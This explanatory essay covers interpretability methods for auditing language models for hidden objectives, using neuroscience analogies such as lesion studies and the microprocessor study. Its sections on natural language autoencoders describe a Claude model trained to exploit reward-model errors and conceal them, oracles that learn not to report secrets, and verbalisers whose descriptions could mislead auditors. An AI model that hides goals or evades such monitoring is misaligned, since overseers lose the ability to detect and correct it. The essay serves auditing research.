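Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied zebra finches, which learn a courtship song when young. A brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls the song's timing. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds still sang, but their songs lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young finches. The same dose injected slightly above Nif had no such effect. On this evidence, Nif seems essential to the song.

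The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds. The birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

The birds can't have relearned the song through practice, because they hadn't been singing. To see what happened in the meantime, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain in more birds while recording from HVC. HVC activity fell sharply and then recovered, and so did the song, which was back to normal by the second day. HVC could apparently produce the song without Nif, but suddenly losing Nif's input temporarily disrupted HVC.

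Researchers found a similar result in rats. Five rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, did far worse when the researchers silenced part of their motor cortex. Yet rats with permanent damage there had performed normally when tested several days later. The team noticed the discrepancy after accidentally injuring one rat's motor cortex during an injection, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*.

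Otchy and colleagues call a circuit "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies such information. A radio's power supply is permissive in this sense, because the radio needs power to play but gets the music from a broadcast signal. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult bird's song, though it has an instructive role when a young bird learns to sing.

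Permanent damage isn't always the better guide. If two regions can each do a job, destroying one may have no lasting effect, even if it had been doing the job. Behavior can also recover without the circuit returning to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal.

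Temporary disruption and permanent damage to the same brain area can have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude describe studies of the frontal eye fields, which help control where people look. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at suppressing eye movements, while people whose frontal eye fields were briefly disrupted with magnetic pulses became better at it.

### Models that compensate at once

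Language models can also compensate for damage within a single calculation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the model's leading answer. If an earlier layer stops supporting that answer, a late layer may lower its score less, so the final score changes less than expected.

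Some developers disable random parts of a model during training, which teaches it to work despite damage. McGrath and colleagues found that models trained without this method also compensated for damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They call a head's direct contribution to the next token's score, or logit, its direct effect. The head may also influence the logit through later parts of the model. To disable a head, they replaced its output with what it had produced on unrelated text. Self-repair is the direct effect lost minus the actual fall in the logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

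Tests on several families of models showed that when many of the later attention heads were disabled one at a time, the rest of the model compensated, an effect called self-repair. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's score went up.

Part of the repair comes from a step that seems too simple to matter. Before computing the logits, a model rescales its final activation to a standard size. If disabling a head makes the activation smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. The change in the correct token's logit is then

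(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S and S′ are the numbers the model divides by before and after the damage. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A rescaling of only 2% has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step might account for about 30% of self-repair.

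Silencing Nif made it look more important to the adult song than it was. Self-repair causes the opposite error in models. When a head is disabled, later parts of the model compensate, so the head looks less important than it was. An auditor who disables a suspicious head and sees no change therefore can't rule it out. One remedy is to hold those later parts at their original values while disabling the head.

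Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Setting a head's output to zero may produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, and those layers may fail for that reason alone. An auditor can check for this by trying several replacements, such as zero, the head's average output, and its output on other text. If the results differ greatly, they reflect the ablation method more than the head's role.

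### What a part does

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. Nif was relevant to the adult song, but the silencing experiment revealed almost nothing about its role. It is also easy to mistake relevance for role in machines, as researchers showed when they disabled the transistors of a computer chip one by one.

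To identify a role, researchers have to say what operation they think the part performs, then work out what should change if they are right and what should stay the same. Suppose that disabling one part of a coding assistant stops it from promoting a company's cloud services. There are at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| What the part might do | What else should happen when it is disabled |
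|---|---|
| Recognise the company's name | The model also gets worse at factual questions about the company |
| Make the model recommend products in general | It recommends other companies' products less often too |
| Represent the company's interests | It stops exaggerating rivals' faults but still answers factual questions correctly |

Only the last would suggest a hidden objective. Without further tests, an auditor could easily report that the model's loyalty is located in a part that only recognises a name.

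Hu and colleagues describe such a test in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the front of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, each might keep a copy that could restore the other, or each might depend on the other throughout. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have left the source of the recovery unclear.

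This approach takes longer than ablating parts until something breaks, and it works only if the researchers think of the right explanation. It also doesn't remove the ambiguity about rewards that Armstrong found even in a program whose code is fully known.

### The case for lesions

Despite these problems, researchers need lesions to find out what most parts of the human brain are necessary for. Scans can't show this, and magnetic pulses reach only some regions near the surface.

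Lesion methods have also improved. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) notes that modern studies often include hundreds of patients, whereas early ones relied on a single case. One study of nearly 500 patients found that damage to parts of the right hemisphere can also impair language. Researchers now combine lesion data with maps of the brain's connections, which helps when damage in different places causes the same problem. For example, amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the region best known for its role in memory.

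Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, go further and propose stroke data as a standard for judging language models. They argue that AI researchers have no independent way to tell which parts of a model matter for language. In studies they cite, models kept their scores on a popular multiple-choice test after researchers removed 40% of their layers, but their next-token predictions got steadily worse. Whether a part seems necessary therefore depends on what researchers measure. Stroke patients offer an outside reference, because the location of the damage alone accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of their long-term language problems.

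The team used data from patients with brain damage who had named pictures (214 people) or completed sentences (184 people). They trained a statistical model to predict the location of a patient's damage from the mix of errors, such as saying "goat" for a different animal or producing a word that sounds similar. Then they disrupted layers of a language model that can also process images, gave it the same tests, and used its errors to predict where a patient with those errors would have damage. They compared this predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. It matched those lesions better than it matched the lesions of randomly chosen patients in 67% of the conditions for naming and 68.3% for sentences.

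This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The predicted lesion and the lesions it is compared with both come from patients' data. If the statistical model works for people, any set of errors that resembles a patient's should tend to produce a match, even if somebody made it up. The experiment shows that a damaged model can make humanlike mixtures of errors, but it reveals little about how the model's parts are organised. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that a match doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Their method is patented, and three of them are affiliated with the company ALLT.AI.

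Even a better version would help little in a search for hidden objectives, because there is no known group of patients in whom a stroke removed one concealed goal and left everything else intact.

### Which interventions an auditor can make

An auditor who wants to show that a model uses some information has to change something and see what happens. What the auditor can change depends on the access:

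| Intervention | What changes | Access needed | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | A detail of the input | Black-box | The model's answer depends on that detail |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, through training on new examples | Grey-box or white-box, depending on the definition | Training can produce or remove the behaviour |
| Steering | Activations, by adding a chosen pattern while the model runs | White-box | The pattern can produce the behaviour |
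| Ablation | One part, which the auditor disables | White-box | The behaviour depends on the part, directly or indirectly |

Changing the prompt is the easiest of these. If an auditor changes only the user's employer from a school to a bank, and over many trials the assistant recommends more expensive services, the model must be using that information, and the auditor doesn't need a probe to show it. But the test doesn't show where in the model the information is or what happens to it there. If the company allows it, the auditor can also edit the model's written reasoning partway through and let the model continue from there.

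An auditor with grey-box access, who can read activations but not change them, may be able to show that a model contains information but not that it uses it. The method of Grootswagers and colleagues is a partial substitute for changing activations. The auditor could check whether a probe's score for "works for a bank" predicts which service the assistant recommends, even among users with similar needs. This would still be a correlation, but it would be better evidence of use than the probe's accuracy. The auditor could then change the prompts and see whether the score and the recommendation change together.

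The effects of fine-tuning are hard to interpret. If a little training makes the model stop promoting the company, the auditor can't tell whether the training removed a goal or only taught the model not to express it. Similarly, training that brings out a behaviour may have created it rather than revealed something the model could already do.

Steering and ablation are the most direct tests. Steering a model by adding a strong "deception" pattern to its activations may make it lie, but that doesn't show that the pattern causes its ordinary lies. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work on songbirds, similarly warned that stimulating neurons may show what a circuit can do without showing what it normally does. Ablation comes closer to testing what the model normally relies on, though self-repair can hide the effect.

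A company could run both tests for the auditor on its own servers. The auditor should also ask for the same tests with random patterns and parts of similar size, because without that comparison it would be hard to tell a specific effect from general damage.

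## Written summaries of a model's activations

A company that won't let an auditor steer or disable parts of its model may still agree to supply a written description of the model's activations. Unlike a probe, a description doesn't require the auditor to decide beforehand what to look for. Researchers now train language models to write these descriptions, but those models make their own mistakes.

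### Word lists and oracles

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens, which needs no training. It treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one, converts it to logits, and lists the tokens that score highest. If a model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the list might include "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". The list has no grammar, so a reader has to guess how its words are connected.

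An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained further to take activations and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answer in full sentences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) says the usual training combines questions about a prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after an activation. Researchers know the right answers for all of these tasks, but not for whether a model has a hidden objective, so an auditor who asks about that has to hope that the training carries over.

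Oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to check. They may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns no more than they would from reading the transcript. Asking repeatedly helps. In one test, models had learned to keep a word secret, and an oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked it ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but they kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

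An oracle can also learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to give clues about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on models with other secrets named it in 71%, and an oracle trained on the model with that secret word named it in only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. A company that trains an oracle on the model it is auditing could therefore teach the oracle not to report whatever is always present in that model, which might include a hidden objective.

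### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and each round of training has four steps:

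1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* for one token at one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of a word, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and outputs its own estimate, *ĥ*.
4. The error is |*h* − *ĥ*|². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small errors.

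The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The training does not check whether the description is true or readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries of the text up to the chosen token, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Later they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. They ask Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbaliser starts by imitating one model's guesses about another.

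### What Anthropic found with them

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which made the team suspect faulty training data. They searched the training data and found examples where somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence that the descriptions can be useful, because the team confirmed the explanation without relying on the NLA.

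The team also used edited descriptions to steer the model. Opus 4.6 had to write a second line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

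In another experiment, the prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the model's activation, then steering the model with the difference between the two versions, produced more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the edit may work like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief.

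The result most relevant to auditors comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that grades answers during training, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to work out why the model behaved oddly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no training data, and in less than 3% without the NLA, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals.

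That is a large improvement, but the agent with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. It also had help that an outside auditor might lack, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for errors in reward models. Summaries from NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they mentioned some of the odd behaviours. An auditor facing an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose.

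### False details

Neurologists use "confabulation" for the invented memories that some patients with brain damage sincerely report. AI researchers have borrowed the word for the false details in NLA descriptions. One description of the carrot rhyme quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention.

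Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. They advise reading descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so they expected training to remove the false ones. However, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat.

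Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The input text didn't support, or contradicted, 76% to 93% of the statements in the NLAs' descriptions. A statement can lack support without being false. But given the same descriptions, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported statements and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

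A false detail can help reconstruction if it is close to the truth. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. A true detail can also earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description correctly narrows this to east or west. If the reconstructor guesses east, it is right half the time and points the opposite way the other half, so its average squared error is 2. Its average error without the description would also be 2, so the verbaliser gets no credit.

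Lek and colleagues address this by also giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy could be either north or east, the description "east or west" lets the reconstructor conclude that the answer is east, so the description earns a reward. In their experiments, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the increase in unsupported statements.

### Why the score can't vouch for the words

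*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users of natural language autoencoders mostly judge the descriptions by the reconstruction score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no such score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

Suppose a verbaliser starts swapping the words "school" and "bank" in its summaries, and the reconstructor swaps them back before processing the text. An activation that used to produce "the user works for a bank" now produces "the user works for a school". The reconstructor outputs the same numbers as before, so the score is unchanged, but an auditor who reads the summary now believes something false.

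The proof covers any relabelling σ that turns each possible text into a different one and can be undone. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, the relabelled pair first applies V and σ, then σ⁻¹ and R. The two relabellings cancel:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

A reconstruction score depends only on the activation that goes in and the one that comes out, so it is the same for both pairs. The relabelling could even swap each true account for a particular false one. A second proposition shows that an auditor who reads the relabelled text normally does just as well as one who reads the original text but gives its words the wrong meanings. How much an auditor learns therefore depends on whether they share the verbaliser's meanings, which the score doesn't measure.

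Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests, this shows that a bad case is possible, not that it is common. Starting from ordinary English summaries makes a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests the reconstructor relies mainly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

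A milder version of the problem has occurred, though. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from deliberately implausible summaries. Its final score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. But a judge found only 0.7% of its statements plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

### What a description can't add

Mutual information, written I(Y; X), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about information that passes through several steps. If the description Z depends on the fact Y only through the activation *h*, then

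I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; *h*).

If an activation carries 0.3 bits about whether the user works for a bank, no description of it can carry more, however good the verbaliser is. Similarly, if a company averages a model's activations before describing them, the description can't restore what the averaging removed.

Denamganaï adds the transcript T to the chain. For any fact Y that the transcript determines, such as what the user asked for, the description Z and the activations *h* satisfy I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; *h*) ≤ I(Y; T). An auditor who has the transcript therefore gains no information about such facts from the description. But activations also depend on the model's weights, so they can carry information that the transcript doesn't contain about tendencies acquired in training, such as a hidden objective. A description could in principle give the auditor some of that information.

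The inequality assumes that the verbaliser's only source of information about the fact is the activation. This assumption may fail for facts about the model, since the verbaliser begins as a copy of it. In Anthropic's auditing test, the verbaliser's weights already contained information about the planted motive. This matters little if the auditor only wants to know whether the motive exists, but it matters more if the auditor wants to claim that the motive was active during a particular reply, because the verbaliser might have drawn it from its weights instead of the activation.

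### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï then measured how much a reader learns from the descriptions that Anthropic's released NLAs produce for two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, the judge, read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

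The judge's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half. Some false accounts look wrong even to a judge with no useful evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description from a different conversation. That score is the floor, and the gain is

(score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For Qwen the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%.

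| What the judge read | Gain over the floor |
|---|---|
| Logit lens, 30 tokens | At most 7% |
| NLA description, Qwen | 12% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma | 19% |
| NLA description, Gemma | About 25% |
| Transcript | 92% to 100% |

The oracle might have done better with specific questions, since Denamganaï only asked it to describe the text.

The judge did much better when the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions, where guessing gives 0.5. The descriptions usually contained enough to recognise the conversation but not enough to get its details right. This fits how NLAs learn, because their training doesn't require a description to rule out a similar but false account.

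The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair to NLAs. The judge saw one description of one activation, while Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur over many tokens. The selection of false accounts also favoured the transcript, since Denamganaï kept only those that a model reading the transcript had rejected. A probe trained on the activations did little better than the judge, so some details may not have been in the activation. Even so, these were the easy cases, where anyone can check the answer.

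### A cause that the descriptions left out

The harder test concerned whether a hint had caused a model's answer. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, sometimes after a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)". If a model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï put the same kind of hint on the answer the model already preferred. In both cases the transcript shows a hint followed by the hinted letter, so telling the cases apart requires the run without the hint.

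A judge could do well on this test just by knowing the subject. The hints that changed an answer pointed to wrong options, while the comparison hints usually pointed to right ones. As a result, naming the hint as the cause whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.82 on one set of questions. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on cases where every hint was wrong.

Linear probes could partly detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. Their AUROC was 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% over its floor on any version of the test, and the language-model judge gained nothing from Qwen's descriptions. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering.

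Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one token position, the one where the probe had worked best for Qwen, so the hint might appear in descriptions of other tokens. The result still shows that an NLA can omit information that a simple probe detects in the same activation.

### Better training

Some of these weaknesses come from the original design. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. They ended training with a short phase in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. The new NLA beat the old one on most of their tests, and its statements about the text were substantially more accurate. Mossing also worked on Anthropic's original paper.

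One group of tests covered facts about a text that Qwen3-8B could not reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's writer or the period of a book. Qwen usually answered better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits how much information a description contains, not how easy that information is to use. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen with the text alone, so the information was in the text.

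To test hints, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked, and asked a judge to tell from the verbaliser's description whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Neither their changes nor longer training improved the result after the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this, though they come from different models and hints, so the verbaliser may be losing the information.

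Penalising false statements can also make descriptions vague, as Bazzani and Mossing found when they did it throughout training. For a notice about Korean classes that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the original NLA named Berkeley and Loyola, both wrong. The NLA trained with the penalty described the setting only as probably a university. Bazzani and Mossing therefore applied the penalty only in the last 50 rounds.

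The penalty also applies only to statements that the judging model can check against the text, so training neither rewards nor penalizes statements about the audited model's inner state. At present, an auditor who finds many false details in a description has reason to doubt the rest of it. After this training, the details will be more accurate, but the claims about motives will be no more reliable.

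Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations before describing them, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation and takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. When a model had a secret word, the word appeared mainly in descriptions from the start of the reply, and averaging over more tokens made it harder to recover. When the model had invented a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging helped until it included text from outside that passage.

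### Reading the text without the activations

Suppose a company sends an auditor 200 descriptions of the coding assistant's activations, and 30 of them mention a wish to promote the favoured cloud service. The auditor can compare their factual details with the transcripts, but would learn more from descriptions of conversations unrelated to cloud services, and of a similar model without the suspected bias. If the wish appears about as often in those descriptions, it probably comes from the verbaliser rather than the assistant's activations.

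The auditor can also ask for several descriptions of each activation and of its neighbours, and give more weight to statements that recur. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this rule only on statements about the text. A verbaliser might repeat a mistaken claim about a motive as consistently as a true one. An auditor who also has black-box access can test the claim by changing the prompts.

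The auditor relies on the company for much of the rest. The company chooses the layer, the tokens and which descriptions to send, and it knows how the verbaliser was trained. The auditor can't recalculate the reconstruction score without the activations and the reconstructor. Editing a description and steering the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions would test whether the activation affects the model's choices, but the company would have to run that test too. The company could also run the verbaliser on a model with a planted goal and let the auditor check whether the descriptions mention that goal.

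An auditor who found no mention of the cloud service in the 200 descriptions would still have little reason to clear the model. All 1,095 of Denamganaï's descriptions omitted the hint, including those of activations recorded just before the hint changed the answer.

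## Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

An auditor who receives only averages, scores or written descriptions can reasonably blame the company for whatever they miss, but full access to the model might not solve most of these problems. Many neuroscientists have hoped that large enough recordings of the brain would eventually explain how it works. Jonas and Kording tested that hope on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They could record everything the chip did, and engineers already understood it, so they could check whether the usual methods of neuroscience gave the right answer.

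### A chip in place of a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, which appeared in 1975 and, in slightly different versions, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. The Visual6502 project had stripped the packaging from several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections between the 6502's 3,510 transistors, each of which works as a switch. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

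"Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?" used three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. It simulated ten seconds of each and recorded only the games starting up, because the simulation was far too slow for anyone to play.

Engineers can explain the 6502 at several levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that turn parts of the chip on and off, carries it out, and fetches the next one. To add two numbers, it sends them through an adder and stores the result in a register, which holds eight binary digits. The adder consists of smaller circuits that each add two digits. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and the circuit carries a 1 if both are. These circuits are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether a neuroscientist's methods would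 lead to anything like this explanation.

### What each method found

Many neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain. Jonas and Kording already had such a map of the chip. Using their own method from *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections and positions. The method separated transistors that store data, those that mostly reverse a signal, and those that control the registers' access to a shared set of wires. An engineer would recognise these groups. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal how the chip carries out an instruction. The map was still necessary for building the simulation.

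To imitate lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The designers didn't make any transistor for a particular game, though someone who knew nothing about chips might call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps with a basic operation, such as adding, and may seem specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games don't use that operation while they start up. Testing a fourth game would probably change the list.

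Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a neuron firing, and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting it. These transistors probably just switched more often at some stages of the game than at others, and the screen's brightness also changed between stages.

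The next method tested for coordination among 64 transistors at the start of Space Invaders. Any two were almost uncorrelated, but the number firing at the same moment varied in a way that wouldn't happen if all 64 were independent. A weak shared influence can produce this pattern. Suppose each transistor has a 10% chance of firing at any moment, except that in one moment out of a hundred the chance rises to 50% for all of them. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.02, but at least half of the 64 fire together about once in 200 moments, which would practically never happen if they were independent. Groups of neurons also show weak correlation between pairs and strong correlation across the group, and researchers often treat this as a clue to how neurons interact. But the chip shows the same pattern even though its transistors interact in very simple ways.

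Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip to imitate signals that combine many cells, such as fMRI. The averages looked surprisingly like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and the fluctuations weakened with frequency roughly as they do in the brain. Neuroscientists have suggested that such rhythms help brain regions communicate. In the chip, they are side effects of repeated operations, and their frequencies reveal little about how information moves.

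Jonas and Kording then used these averages to work out which regions influence which. Their method, Granger causality, predicts a signal Y twice, first from Y's own past and then from the past of both Y and another signal, X. The usual measure is

log(error variance without X / error variance with X).

If X adds nothing, this is zero. If X reduces the error variance from 4 to 3, it is about 0.29, and researchers say that X "Granger-causes" Y.

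The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Nobody could have told which results to believe without an engineer's knowledge of the chip. One general weakness of the method is that X may help to predict Y only because something else drives X first and Y a moment later. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions, but it can't account for anything outside them.

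The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used every transistor at once and described their activity as mixtures of a few shared signals. If the table X holds the activity of every transistor at every moment, the method searches for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, that minimise |WH − X|². Jonas and Kording chose six shared signals because that number gave the easiest results to interpret. Two of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

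These are real features of the chip, and finding them is probably the most impressive of the results. But Jonas and Kording found the matches by comparing the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew. A researcher without that list would have found the six signals but couldn't have identified them. Knowing that the chip has a clock also doesn't explain how it adds.

### Complete data without a theory

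Coarse measurement explains little of what went wrong in the study. Only the regional averages, and the Granger analysis based on them, involved coarse measurement. The other methods used complete, noise-free data, and each lesion disabled exactly one transistor.

The analysis lacked a theory of what the parts might be doing. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. They could have looked for a group of transistors that always produced the right sum and carry for two binary digits, and they would have known when they had found it. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University made a similar point to Communications of the ACM. Astronomers had plenty of data on the planets, and Kepler found laws that described their motion, but Newton's ideas of force and gravity were needed to explain it.

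More access alone therefore wouldn't be enough for an audit. Suppose an auditor with white-box access to the coding assistant disables each neuron in turn and lists the ones whose loss stops it from recommending the favoured company. Like the list of Donkey Kong transistors, this list could be accurate and still explain very little. The auditor would also need some idea of how a model might represent a company's interests and act on them. Access would then be very useful for testing that idea.

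Jonas and Kording took their inspiration from an essay by a cell biologist. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find a wire that stops the music when it is missing, and name the long extendable object at the end of it the Most Important Component. Another would find that some radios need a graphite object instead, and call that the Really Important Component. The two camps would argue until somebody found a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (They are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

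Eventually the biologists would know every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. They could then fix the radio if a part was visibly burnt, but probably not if several parts were out of tune, because those parts would look the same and be connected the same way. This difficulty is extreme in AI models, because further training usually changes only a model's weights and leaves its parts and connections the same. A model with a planted goal can therefore have exactly the same wiring diagram as the original.

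Lazebnik blamed biologists' vague diagrams and wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits. His own radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was lost.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists were divided about the chip study. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some people said they had thought of the same experiment ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading".

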